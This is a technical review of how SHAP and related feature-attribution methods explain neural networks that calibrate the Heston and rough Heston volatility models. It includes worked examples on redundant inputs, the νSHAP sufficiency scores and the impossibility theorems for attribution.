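Brigo and colleagues also suggest that Shapley values can help choose a network's design. The fully connected network was more accurate, and its SHAP values fitted the theory better. This reasoning risks being circular, because it uses the sensible SHAP results on the fully connected network as grounds for trusting both SHAP and the network.

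For ξ, SHAP pointed to the at-the-money volatility on the convolutional network. Huang took this as evidence against the network, but someone who doubted SHAP could have blamed the method instead.

The calibration errors partly address this objection because they don't depend on any attribution. The fully connected network's smaller errors are a good reason to prefer it for these data, but they settle the choice without SHAP. The errors also can't show that SHAP described either network correctly, since an attribution method can misdescribe an accurate network.

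To test whether SHAP helps in choosing a network, one would have to rank many networks by their SHAP maps before looking at their errors, then check whether that ranking matches the ranking by error. With only two networks, a random guess would pick the better one half the time. The networks would also all need the same inputs and training target. Here the two designs differed in both, so even the gap in accuracy may not be due to the convolutional layers alone.

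### Which findings survive

The best-supported finding about attribution is that SHAP linked v₀ to short maturities and θ to long ones. This link appeared in both networks, including the one without whitening, and the average-variance formula predicts it. The result for κ has similar but weaker support. The wings' importance for ρ is also plausible, although one of the convolutional network's top two inputs for ρ had a strike of 90%, which is not really in the wings.

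Seven methods showed that short maturities are important overall to the fully connected network, so this result also looks solid. But the methods aren't independent, because most of them use the network's derivatives or closely related quantities, and whitening affected them all.

The finding that LIME was unreliable holds for the settings in the study. The results don't support the broader claim that global methods beat local ones, because DeepLIFT and LRP agreed with SHAP where the study compared them on the same basis, and the study never tested those two methods parameter by parameter.

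### What a tester could compute instead

Heston calibration does have some exact answers. Let yᵢ be the implied volatility at point i, pₖ one of the five parameters and gⱼ the network's estimate of parameter j. If the network recovers the parameters perfectly, then for every pair of parameters

Σᵢ (∂gⱼ/∂yᵢ) · (∂yᵢ/∂pₖ) = 1 if j = k, and 0 otherwise

The sum runs over all 88 points. A small rise in ρ, for example, moves the whole surface, and the network should raise its estimate of ρ by the same amount and leave its other four estimates unchanged. The tester can get the surface's derivatives by pricing it again with each parameter slightly higher and slightly lower, which takes ten extra surfaces, and the network's derivatives by automatic differentiation. The tester can then use the 25 sums to check whether the network has learned the right responses.

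They don't fix the attribution of each point, because each parameter has 88 derivatives and only five equations to satisfy. Many different heat maps are compatible with perfect calibration. To single one out, the tester needs a rule for surfaces that the Heston model cannot produce exactly. Traditional calibration has such a rule, which is to choose the parameters with the smallest sum of squared errors. If J is the table of derivatives ∂yᵢ/∂pₖ, the derivatives of this calibration at a surface that the model fits exactly are

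(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. This gives a reference for raw gradients. A network could differ from it and still calibrate perfectly, because its training data contained only exact Heston surfaces.

The network side of the four-way comparison can still test whether SHAP describes the network. The 88 inputs have about 3 × 10²⁶ possible combinations, too many to compute Shapley values exactly, but random orders of the inputs give a good estimate. Each order takes 89 network outputs, so 10,000 orders take 890,000, which is little computation for a network with 10,396 weights. The tester would compare Deep SHAP with these estimates for each parameter, using the same background data, and then repeat the comparison for DeepLIFT with the average surface as the baseline. This would measure how much better SHAP is, if it is better at all.

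## Inputs that carry the same information, and the rough Heston studies

Two networks can calibrate equally well and still have different correct attributions. Five Heston parameters determine all 88 implied volatilities, or quotes, on the grid in the previous section. The quotes therefore carry largely the same information, and a network can recover each parameter from many different combinations of them.

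### Two quotes that both equal the parameter

Suppose a surface has only two quotes, x₁ and x₂, and both equal the parameter in every training example. A network that computes

w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

is then always right, whatever the value of w. If the parameter is 2 above its baseline, the first quote's attribution is 2w and the second's is 2(1 − w). With w at 0.9, that gives 1.8 and 0.2. With w at 0.5, it gives 1.0 each. Both answers describe their own network correctly, and the formula can't favour either, because it doesn't contain w.

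The value of w depends on where training starts. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. The two quotes are equal, so both weights move by the same amount until they add up to 1:

| Starting weights | Final weights |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.6 and −0.2 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| −0.3 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |

The credit each quote gets also depends on its units. If the data record the second quote as ten times the parameter, that quote gets 99% of the credit when training starts from zero.

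Noise in the quotes can make one choice of weights better than the others. Suppose the first quote equals the parameter plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2. If the network gives them weights of w and 1 − w, the variance of its error is w² + 4(1 − w)², which is lowest when w is 0.8. A network trained on enough of these data will weight the quotes in a ratio of about 4 to 1. If the noise in both quotes were a hundred times smaller, the best weights would be the same, but training would take longer to find them because the differences in error would be tiny.

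Adding noise therefore gives a tester a unique right answer, but that answer depends on the noise levels. Swapping the two levels swaps the weights. For option quotes, a tester could sensibly base each quote's noise on the gap between its bid and ask prices.

Exact duplicates can also test an attribution method. The tester adds a copy of one input, trains several networks from different starting weights, and changes one copy at a time to measure how much each network relies on it. If a method describes the network, its attributions should match how much the network relies on each copy. Conditional Shapley values would fail this test because either copy determines the other, so each gets half the credit whatever the weights.

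### The least-squares answer for a real surface

The previous section gave (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ as the derivatives of traditional least-squares calibration. J has a row for each quote and a column for each parameter. To see where the expression comes from, let y be the observed quotes and F(p) the model's quotes at parameters p. Where the sum of squared errors is smallest,

Jᵀ(y − F(p)) = 0

Now change the quotes slightly, by dy. The best parameters move by some amount dp, and the model's quotes move by J·dp. If the model fitted the original surface exactly, y − F(p) was zero, so the change in J itself has no effect, and

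Jᵀ(dy − J·dp) = 0, which gives dp = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ·dy

Each row of (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ shows how one estimated parameter responds to each quote. In the example with two equal quotes, J is a column of two ones, so the weights are 0.5 and 0.5.

Cui, del Baño Rollin and Germano (2015), in *Full and fast calibration of the Heston stochastic volatility model*, derived formulas for the derivatives of the Heston price with respect to all five parameters. Using them was about ten times faster than changing each parameter slightly and repricing. They minimised squared errors in prices, which gives a different answer from minimising squared errors in implied volatilities. A price error is roughly the volatility error multiplied by vega, so options with high vega count for more. For one-year options with the stock at 100, volatility at 20% and an interest rate of zero, a quote at a strike of 100 counts about 40 times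 as much as a quote at 150.

A small case shows how far a network can depart from least squares. Suppose κ, the speed of reversion, is known to be 5. Take three quotes, each the square of an at-the-money implied volatility, and assume that each equals the average variance the model expects up to its maturity. The formula in the previous section then gives v₀ a weight of 0.79 in the quote at 0.1 years, 0.32 at 0.6 years and 0.10 at two years, and θ the rest. Each of these three sets of weights recovers v₀ exactly:

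| | 0.1 years | 0.6 years | 2 years | Error if each quote has noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.27 | 0.13 | −0.40 | 1.337 |
| Ignoring 0.6 years | 1.31 | 0 | −0.31 | 1.346 |
| Ignoring two years | 1.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 1.522 |

The middle quote has a positive weight in the first row, none in the second and a negative weight in the third. Least squares has the smallest error when all quotes have equal, independent noise, but its advantage over the second row is less than 1%. On exact surfaces it has no advantage, so training a network on them does not favor least squares.

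On the full grid of 88 quotes, the weights for each parameter can differ from least squares in 83 independent ways without affecting calibration. A tester who wants a network to match the least-squares answer should therefore add small, equal noise to the quotes before training.

Parameters that can offset each other, such as κ and the volatility of variance, are a separate problem. Cui and colleagues describe the function they minimise as a narrow valley with a flat bottom. JᵀJ is then nearly singular, and the least-squares weights become very large. In the example above, quotes at 1.5 and two years would determine v₀ exactly, with weights of 27.1 and −26.1. A network could use those two quotes to calibrate perfectly on exact data, but with real quotes the weights would multiply any noise by about 38.

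### The rough Heston model

In the Heston model, the variance follows a path about as jagged as that of a stock price. Measured volatility is rougher than that. The rough Heston model allows for this by changing how past shocks affect today's variance:

v(t) = v₀ + [1/Γ(H + ½)] · ∫₀ᵗ (t − s)^(H−½) · {κ[θ − v(s)]ds + ξ·√v(s)·dW(s)}

Γ is a standard function that extends the factorial, and W is the source of random shocks to the variance. The sixth parameter, H, is the Hurst exponent, which lies between 0 and ½. At ½, the power of (t − s) is always 1 and the equation becomes the ordinary Heston model. Lower values give recent shocks more weight. At 0.1, a value typical of measured volatility, a shock from one trading day ago has about nine times the direct weight of a shock from a year ago.

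This change makes prices harder to compute because the function inside Heston's pricing integral no longer has a closed form. A computer must first solve another equation numerically and then approximate the integral. Brigo, Huser and Leonte (2026), in *Uncertainty and Explainability in Deep Rough Volatility*, report that this procedure becomes unstable at short maturities and for strikes far from the stock price. They simulated paths of the stock instead and compared the implied volatilities from the two approaches. The median difference was 0.02 percentage points, and the 95th percentile was 0.10. Neither approach is exact, so these differences don't measure the error of either one.

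The errors grow when a tester needs derivatives. If each implied volatility is off by up to e, raising and lowering a parameter by h gives a derivative that may be off by up to e/h, which grows as h shrinks. Simulating both surfaces with the same random numbers helps because much of the error then cancels.

### Four methods on one small network

Yuan and colleagues repeated the original Heston study with the rough Heston model. They simulated 10,000 surfaces, each with nine strikes from 60% to 140% of the stock price and six maturities from 0.6 to 2 years. They scaled and whitened the 54 quotes on each surface, then trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate the model's six parameters from them.

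Their first network, trained on narrow parameter ranges, did badly on parameters outside those ranges, especially κ and the correlation ρ, so they used a network trained on wider ranges for the attributions. They applied LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and Deep SHAP, with 1,000 background surfaces for Deep SHAP.

All four methods gave the most importance to quotes at low strikes, and DeepLIFT, LRP and SHAP also favoured the shortest maturities. LIME and SHAP both ranked the quote at a strike of 60% and a maturity of 0.6 years highest. LIME's results were scattered in the original study, which used a network with 10,396 weights. The network here had 372, so a linear fit may describe it better.

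The methods agreed less about individual parameters:

| Parameter | DeepLIFT | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | No clear pattern | Shortest maturity, low strikes |
| θ | Longest maturities | Shortest maturity, low strikes |
| κ | Short maturities, low strikes | Medium maturities, low strikes |
| ξ | Short maturities, low strikes | Medium maturities, low strikes |
| ρ | Long maturities, high strikes | 0.6 and 1.8 years, both wings |
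| H | Short maturities, mainly low strikes | Shortest maturity, low strikes |

For the long-run variance θ, DeepLIFT matches theory and SHAP contradicts it. For LRP, the paper links θ to short maturities in its results but to long ones in its discussion. Redundant quotes can't explain the disagreement between DeepLIFT and SHAP, because both methods were applied to the same network. The more likely cause is the baseline, which was an array of zeros for DeepLIFT and 1,000 real surfaces for SHAP.

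A network with 54 inputs, six outputs and 372 weights can have only six hidden units, so all six estimates depend on the surface through the same six weighted sums. The attribution maps for different parameters therefore share patterns. Because the inputs are redundant, a second training run could produce six different sums. Training ten networks and comparing their maps would show which patterns persist.

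Yuan and colleagues explain the importance of low strikes with a known property of the rough Heston model. At short maturities, implied volatility rises much more steeply towards low strikes in this model than in the ordinary one. This explanation is plausible, but their shortest maturity was 0.6 years, six times the shortest in the original Heston study. The top-ranked quote was also at the corner of the grid, where it has fewer neighbours carrying similar information. Training a network on ordinary Heston surfaces over the same grid would show whether the pattern comes from roughness or from the grid.

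As in the original study, a few calibration errors were large, and Yuan and colleagues also suspect that several parameter sets can produce the same surface. If so, changing the network could not fully fix the problem.

### Sensitivity and sufficiency

SHAP measures how the output changes when an input takes its explained value. A different question is whether knowing that input is enough to keep the output where it is. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that SHAP can mislead people who want an answer to the second question. One of their examples has two inputs, each 0 or 1:

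| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The point being explained has both inputs at 1. When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is. If all four rows are equally common, the average output is 0.75 with neither input fixed, 1.00 with x₁ fixed at 1, and 1.25 with x₂ fixed at 1. Fixing x₁ before x₂ raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it after x₂ lowers the average by 0.25, so the Shapley value is zero for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂.

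Their alternative, νSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but gives a set of inputs the value 1 if fixing them guarantees an output close to the explained one, and 0 otherwise. Here x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. The scores are never negative, and they add up to 1 whenever the full set of inputs has value 1 and the empty set has value 0.

SHAP's value of zero in this example is the correct average of two opposite effects, so the example does not prove SHAP wrong. But νSHAP is useful for calibration because it shows whether part of a surface is enough to determine a parameter.

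Proving that a set of quotes is sufficient would require checking every possible surface. Marques-Silva and colleagues instead search a sample for a counterexample, meaning a case that matches the explained one on the fixed inputs but has a different output. They call the resulting explanations "data-accurate, but not model-accurate".

In the two-quote example, if both quotes equal the parameter in every sampled case, fixing either one also fixes the other. Each quote is therefore sufficient on its own and gets half the credit, even if the network ignores one of them. This version of νSHAP can show which inputs carry the information, but not which one the network uses.

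### SHAP and νSHAP on calibration networks

Afzali and colleagues applied both methods to the Heston model on the 88-point grid and to the rough Heston model on two other grids. One had 54 points, with maturities from 0.6 to 2 years, and the other had 110 points, with maturities from 0.02 to 0.50 years.

They compared three network designs. The first was an ordinary fully connected network. The second was a highway network, where each layer mixes its input with a transformed version of it, and a learned gate sets the proportions. The third learns separate scores for the input and the transformed version, then converts them into proportions that add up to 1. As Afzali and colleagues point out, the third design can represent exactly the same functions as the second, but it trains differently. It had the lowest average error on all three grids:

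| Average error | Fully connected | Highway | Highway with two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heston | 0.0150 | 0.0091 | 0.0079 |
| Rough Heston, long maturities | 0.0010 | 0.0021 | 0.00046 |
| Rough Heston, short maturities | 0.0032 | 0.0039 | 0.0027 |

These are averages over parameters in different units. In the best Heston network, κ alone accounts for more than three-quarters of the total.

Afzali and colleagues explained 50 surfaces for each network, using 100 others as background. SHAP concentrated importance in small regions, mostly at short maturities and in the wings, while νSHAP spread it more widely. For H on the short-maturity grid, SHAP assigned importance to one small region and νSHAP to much of the surface. They conclude that many quotes carry overlapping information about the parameters.

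They also compared the fully connected network with the best network on the long-maturity grid. Some regions differed, but the main patterns were similar for both methods. The similarity in SHAP is some evidence that the two networks use the surface in similar ways. Agreement in νSHAP is almost automatic, because the method uses only the network's outputs on the explained and background surfaces. Two accurate networks have nearly the same outputs there, so with the same samples their νSHAP maps should nearly match, whatever the networks do internally.

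SHAP, by contrast, mixes quotes from different surfaces, and the mixtures may be impossible under the model. Afzali and colleagues give this as a second reason the two methods can disagree, besides the difference between sensitivity and sufficiency.

### When sufficiency means only that nothing matched

The νSHAP results depend on what counts as a match. Afzali and colleagues treated two surfaces as matching on an input if its whitened values were within 0.05 of each other. They acknowledge that if no background surface matches the explained one on the fixed inputs, the set counts as sufficient because there is no counterexample.

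This probably happened most of the time. Whitening gives each input a standard deviation of about 1. If the whitened inputs are roughly normal and independent, two random surfaces are within 0.05 of each other on a given input about 2.8% of the time. Of 100 background surfaces, an average of about 3 would match on a given input and 0.08 on a given pair. Nearly any pair of inputs would then count as sufficient, even if neither contained any information about the parameter.

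That limits how much the scores can vary. If almost every pair is sufficient, an input can receive credit only when it comes first or second in the order, which happens in 2 of every 88 orders on average. The average score is 1/88, so no input could score much more than twice the average, however informative it was. The diffuse maps may partly reflect this limit rather than redundancy in the surface.

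The standard for counting two outputs as similar was also loose. For each parameter, the tolerance was the typical difference between the network's estimates for an explained surface and a background surface. If the estimates are spread evenly over the parameter's range, the tolerance is about a quarter of that range, or about 2.4 for κ in the Heston model, which ran from 0.5 to 10. An original estimate of 5 would then count as preserved if the new estimate was anywhere from 2.6 to 7.4, although the best network's average error for κ was only 0.03.

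A tester could check this by reporting how many background surfaces match at each step. Widening the input tolerance to 0.5 would give about 28 matches on one input, 8 on two and 2 on three. Keeping it at 0.05 but using 100,000 background surfaces would give about 80 matches on two inputs and 2 on three. If the maps stayed diffuse even with many matches, redundancy would be the better explanation.

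### Removing two-thirds of the quotes

Afzali and colleagues then used the νSHAP map to shrink the long-maturity grid. They kept the region with the highest scores, at the shorter maturities, and discarded about 67% of the inputs. Retraining the best network on the remaining inputs gave an average error of 0.00039, compared with 0.00046 on the full grid. Both networks were very accurate, since always guessing the middle of each parameter's range would give an error of about 0.032.

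The smaller grid did not increase the error for any parameter. The error for κ stayed at 0.0011, and the error for v₀ fell from 0.00020 to 0.00012. The average error between the original surfaces and the implied volatilities computed from the estimated parameters also fell, from 0.041 to 0.026 percentage points. Afzali and colleagues suggest that removing weakly informative quotes made the problem easier to learn, but say that part of the improvement may be due to chance variation in training.

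The experiment is good evidence that the full grid contains more quotes than the network needs, but much weaker evidence that νSHAP chose the right ones. If the surface is highly redundant, many other choices might work equally well. A fair comparison would select the same number of quotes at random, by SHAP and by even spacing over the grid, then retrain networks on each set with several seeds.

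The data also contained no market noise. As the earlier long-maturity example shows, two exact quotes can determine v₀ even when they would be almost useless in practice. Before dropping quotes from a real calibration system, a bank would need to repeat the test with realistic errors in the quotes.

### Whitening a surface that has few dimensions

Redundant inputs worsen the blurring that whitening causes in heat maps. Whitening finds the independent directions in which surfaces vary, then rescales them all to the same variance, which greatly amplifies any direction with almost no variation.

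In their 2026 simulations, Brigo and colleagues generated 500,000 rough Heston surfaces with 63 quotes each. The 20 directions with the most variation accounted for more than 99.9999% of the total. The team gave its networks only those 20, because the others had variances so close to zero that rescaling them was numerically unstable.

Full whitening would have kept all 63 directions. The 43 weakest held less than 0.0001% of the variance in the original surfaces, but would have made up 68% of the variance in the networks' inputs. Much of what whitening magnified could have been pricing or rounding error.

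The other studies used different grids and pricing methods, so these figures don't apply to them exactly. But their surfaces also depend smoothly on five or six parameters, and probably have many directions with almost no variance. This could explain why some inputs in the original Heston study remained correlated after whitening. It also casts doubt on the νSHAP matching rule, because two surfaces that a trader would consider almost identical could still fail to match on a whitened input that is mostly magnified error.

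### Attributing what the surface reveals about a parameter

A calibration network normally returns a single estimate of each parameter, even when several values fit the surface almost equally well. Brigo and colleagues instead trained networks to estimate a probability distribution for each parameter given the surface.

They did this by classification, training a network to tell two sets of examples apart. One set paired each surface with the parameter that produced it, and the other paired it with a random value from the parameter's range. If the network's output makes a pair three times as likely to be real as random, that parameter value is three times as probable given the surface as it was before. In tests on new surfaces, the estimated distributions were neither too narrow nor too wide.

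This remaining uncertainty can affect prices. Options on realised variance pay out if the stock's variance over the option's life exceeds a set level. Pricing them with a single estimate of the parameters gave an error of more than 1% in about a fifth of cases.

Hellinger-SHAP attributes the narrowing of the distribution instead of the estimate itself. It measures narrowing with the squared Hellinger distance between the distribution p before seeing the surface and the distribution q afterwards:

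1 − ∫ √(p·q)

The distance is 0 if the surface provides no information and approaches 1 as the range of plausible values shrinks. Suppose every value in a range is equally likely beforehand. If the surface leaves only a quarter of the range possible, with those values still equally likely, the distance is 1 − √0.25 = 0.5. If it leaves a hundredth, the distance is 0.9.

To explain a surface, the method takes the 100 surfaces most similar to it as background and uses Kernel SHAP to attribute the distance. Similar backgrounds make the mixed surfaces more realistic, though Brigo and colleagues acknowledge that some may still be impossible under the model. The attributions refer to the original quotes because the network itself performs the reduction to 20 directions.

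Hellinger-SHAP replaces a quote with one from a similar surface instead of removing it. The attributions therefore add up to the difference in narrowing between the explained surface and its neighbours, but are easy to misread as adding up to the total narrowing.

If the noise is normal and the parameter is well inside a wide range, the two noisy quotes from the start of this section narrow the parameter to a standard deviation of 0.89, whatever their values. Changing either quote's value shifts the distribution but doesn't change its width. Hellinger-SHAP would give each quote an attribution of almost zero, although together they provide all the information.

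To measure how much information each quote carries, a tester would have to re-estimate the distribution without it. For the two noisy quotes, the distribution's standard deviation is 1 with only the first, 2 with only the second and 0.89 with both. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, can measure this narrowing. If the parameter was initially equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width 20, the Shapley values are 1.19 for the first quote and 0.50 for the second. Doing this for 63 quotes would require a network that can handle missing inputs.

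Brigo and colleagues averaged the absolute attributions over 500 surfaces. Quotes at strikes above the stock price had relatively large attributions for all six parameters, especially at medium and long maturities. The longest maturities mattered most for κ and θ. For H, importance was spread across maturities, and even for v₀ it was not concentrated at the shortest ones. Using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead gave similar maps.

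Yuan and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with importance at low strikes and short maturities. Explaining narrowing instead of an estimate is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, because ordinary SHAP maps for networks that return single estimates highlighted broadly the same regions in the 2026 study. But the two studies used different parameter ranges, maturities and preprocessing, and defined strikes differently. Yuan and colleagues fixed each strike as a percentage of the stock price. Brigo and colleagues moved the strikes outwards when volatility or maturity increased, so that each column of the grid stayed at a comparable place on the smile. Training the same network design on both grids, with the same parameter ranges and several seeds, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the grid.

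## What a pass or a failure says about more opaque models

A lender wants to know whether an attribution method works on its own default model, which has no answer key. What a test on a known formula can tell the lender depends on where the error appeared:

| Test result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The method is wrong on the formula itself | The method, its settings or its software does not compute what it is meant to compute |
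| The method is right on the formula but misses the network's exact values | The method has trouble with functions as uneven as a trained network |
| The method matches the network's exact values, but these differ from the formula's | The network learned something other than the formula |
| Everything agrees | The method works for functions, inputs and baselines like these |

One clear error on a known formula disproves the claim that a method always returns, for example, Shapley values. But the error may come from one software version or from too few samples, so the tester should try another version and more samples before rejecting the method.

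A pass gives weaker support, and how much depends on what the tester repeated. If a method passes at 1,000 randomly drawn explained points, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate at such points on that network is below 0.3%. If it passes on ten networks trained from different seeds, we can only be 95% confident that its failure rate among such networks is below 26%. For four formulas, the limit is 53%, and even that assumes that someone drew the formulas at random from the models the method will later explain. Nobody does this, so applying a result from Black-Scholes to a default model relies on how similar the two are.

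### What usually differs in practice

A bank's model may have hundreds of inputs, so Kernel SHAP has to sample their combinations. Sarpong and Commey note that sampling can make Kernel SHAP violate monotonicity. A pass on five inputs with every combination included therefore gives no evidence about the sampling error a bank would face.

A tester can increase the number of inputs and still compute the exact attribution. For example, a portfolio of 50 calls on 50 different stocks has 201 inputs, because each call has its own stock price, strike, volatility and maturity, and all share one interest rate. The portfolio's value is the sum of the call values, so each input's baseline Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual calls. Computing the exact attribution therefore requires only 50 × 32 = 1,600 call prices, even though the 201 inputs have about 3 × 10⁶⁰ subsets.

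The portfolio also shows why network errors matter more when there are many inputs. If the portfolio's value rises by 1,000, the average attribution is only about 5. A network whose output is off by up to 10 can shift any one attribution by up to 20, enough to reverse most of the ranking.

Real data differ from a simple simulation in other ways too, and a tester can add most of them to the formula:

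- Noise: add random errors to the prices before training.
- Jumps: use a digital option or a credit scorecard, and leave out methods that need derivatives.
- Unknown dependence: take the inputs from real market or customer records and compute only the output with the formula.
- Changing markets: train on calm periods and explain prices from a turbulent one.

Dependence between inputs deserves particular attention because the rankings fell so far in the Bank Underground experiment once the inputs were correlated. It can also make rankings change when a bank retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets it examined. It gives the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Retraining the model with another random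 seed can change which of the two SHAP ranks first.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and rank every input. They propose averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the models disagree. Averaging suits someone who wants to know what the data support, but a refused applicant's decision came from one particular model, which the average may not describe.

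### The impossibility theorems

Even a perfectly computed attribution may not tell users what they want to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied people who use attributions to infer how a model behaves near the explained point, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear:

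- A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the explained output and the average output over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Caraker and colleagues mistakenly summarise the theorem as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Caraker and colleagues themselves use "complete" to describe a ranking that includes every input, which is a different property.

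Three option contracts at expiry are enough to show the idea of the proof. The stock is at 100 and the baseline is 80. The first contract is a call with a strike of 90. The second is a butterfly, made up of one call bought at a strike of 80, two sold at 95 and one bought at 110. The third combines the call at 90 with a put at 95.

| Contract | Pays at 80 | Pays at 100 | Pays at 105 | Stock's attribution |
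|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 0 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Butterfly | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Call and put | 15 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

The stock price is the only input, so a complete method must attribute the whole difference between the payoffs at 100 and at 80 to it. The call and the butterfly get the same attribution, although a rise in the stock price raises the call's payoff and lowers the butterfly's. The call alone and the call with the put behave identically near 100, yet their attributions have opposite signs.

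The theorem generalises this. For any behaviour near the explained point and any number, a rich enough class of models contains a model with that behaviour and with that number as the input's attribution. This is possible because the model can be adjusted far from the explained point, where the baseline lies. A class is rich enough if it can combine the chosen local behaviour with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do. Linear models are too restricted, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

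"No better than guessing" refers here to worst-case accuracy. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the output rises or falls with an input. If the rule recognises every falling model at least 80% of the time, there are rising models that it gets right at most 20% of the time. Someone who ignored the attribution and guessed "falling" 80% of the time would do equally well.

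This statement is about the worst case, and a user might do better on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered simple random models such as ax² − x, where a comes from a standard normal distribution, and explained them at x = 1. If the baseline is −0.9 or 0.9 with equal probability, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs 31% of the time. They state that the signs disagree at least a quarter of the time for any baseline where the average of x² is between ½ and 1. That claim is too broad, because a baseline fixed at 0.9 meets the condition but the signs disagree only 0.9% of the time. A baseline close to the explained point makes an attribution much more informative about the slope.

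### The experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran tests on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 examples per network. To measure how a network behaved, they moved one input by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict both which direction raised the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to that input.

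SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. Raw gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly perturbed inputs, did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

Some of the failures in predicting direction came from how the researchers used the attributions. They took a larger attribution as a sign that raising the input would raise the output, regardless of whether the input was above or below its baseline. Suppose the output rises by 2 for each unit of an input, and the input is 3 units below its baseline. The correct attribution is −6, but the researchers would count it as evidence that raising the input lowers the output. Dividing the attribution by the input's difference from its baseline, −3, recovers the slope of 2.

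With the average as the baseline, about half the inputs are below it, so results under this scoring rule would be close to guessing even on a linear model. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each input's minimum, which no input can be below. But even then it was often close to guessing, so the scoring rule cannot account for all the failures.

### Why a pass on Black-Scholes does not contradict the theorems

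A formula test checks whether a method calculates an attribution correctly. In the table of contracts, a method that returns 10, 10 and −5 passes on all three. The theorem concerns someone who sees only the 10 and has to decide whether the contract is a call or a butterfly. A method can pass the test even though the theorem holds, because a correct attribution of 10 doesn't identify the contract.

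In Black-Scholes, a call's price always rises with the stock price, so when the stock is above its baseline, a positive attribution goes with a positive slope. The tester knows this from the formula rather than from the attribution. A user who reads attributions the same way in a default model is assuming that the model's output never switches between rising and falling as an input increases, and a good score on Black-Scholes is no evidence for that assumption. It can fail even for a simple credit formula such as the Merton model, where higher volatility can raise or lower the risk of default.

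### Restricting the class or the question

One reply to the theorems is that users rarely face an unrestricted model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a user learns from an explanation beyond the prediction. They start with the functions that the user considers possible and that match the prediction, then keep only those that would get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this narrowing can rule out some pattern of outputs on a random sample of other points.

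By this standard, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees unless their depth has a known limit. Gradients are uninformative for smooth functions, even those with a known limit on their slope, because the slope can change immediately beyond the explained point. They become informative when the user also knows how fast the slope can change. For the unrestricted classes, collecting explanations at any finite number of additional points doesn't help.

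Black-Scholes shows how much more can be inferred from a gradient when curvature is limited. The one-year call with the stock and strike at 100 has a delta of 0.637. With the other inputs fixed, its gamma never exceeds 0.022 in magnitude when the stock is between 90 and 110. These two facts imply that a 10-point rise in the stock must add between 5.3 and 7.5 to the call's price. The actual increase is 7.2. Without the limit on gamma, the same delta would also be consistent with a call price that started to fall once the stock had risen by a cent.

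A bank could seek a similar guarantee by limiting the depth of its trees or by building a model whose output can only rise with certain inputs. Günther and colleagues add that the user must also know about the limit, and that an informative explanation can still be unhelpful. SHAP scores can also mislead even when the slope is limited, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) includes an example of such a function.

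Another reply is to ask a narrower question. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the raw gradient reliably shows whether an output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In one of their examples, the user wants to know whether altering ten inputs by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the model's output can change no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs find such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A lender testing one input for one applicant needs far fewer runs and no attribution method.

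### Do results carry over between benchmarks?

So far, the same methods have not performed best on every benchmark with a known answer, partly because the benchmarks define the right answer differently. A pass on Black-Scholes would be more persuasive if they had.

An older benchmark strongly favoured SHAP. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 formulas that were sums of separate terms, some involving several inputs. They also trained additive models on real data, including a set of home-equity credit applications. They compared the contributions each method assigned with the model's terms using cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of numbers are in the same proportions. On a neural network trained on the credit data, the distance was 0.001 for SHAP and 0.193 for LIME. On a model made of smooth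 curves, the distances were 0.003 and 0.949.

This answer key suits SHAP because, for a sum of separate functions, an input's SHAP value is its own term minus that term's average, and the researchers added the average back before scoring. They scored LIME by multiplying each coefficient by the input's value. That product may not equal the term if the term is a curve.

All the methods did worse on formulas with more inputs and more interactions. Where several inputs interacted, the benchmark compared the sum of their contributions with the sum of the terms they shared. Exact SHAP values should pass that comparison however strong the interaction is, so at least part of SHAP's drop in accuracy is probably estimation error.

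Another 2023 benchmark, *XAI-TRIS*, gave much bleaker results. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy 64-by-64-pixel images and trained classifiers to tell the two classes of image apart. They compared 16 attribution methods with four maps that ignored the classifier: random numbers, two edge-detection filters and the image itself. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform the random numbers or the edge filters.

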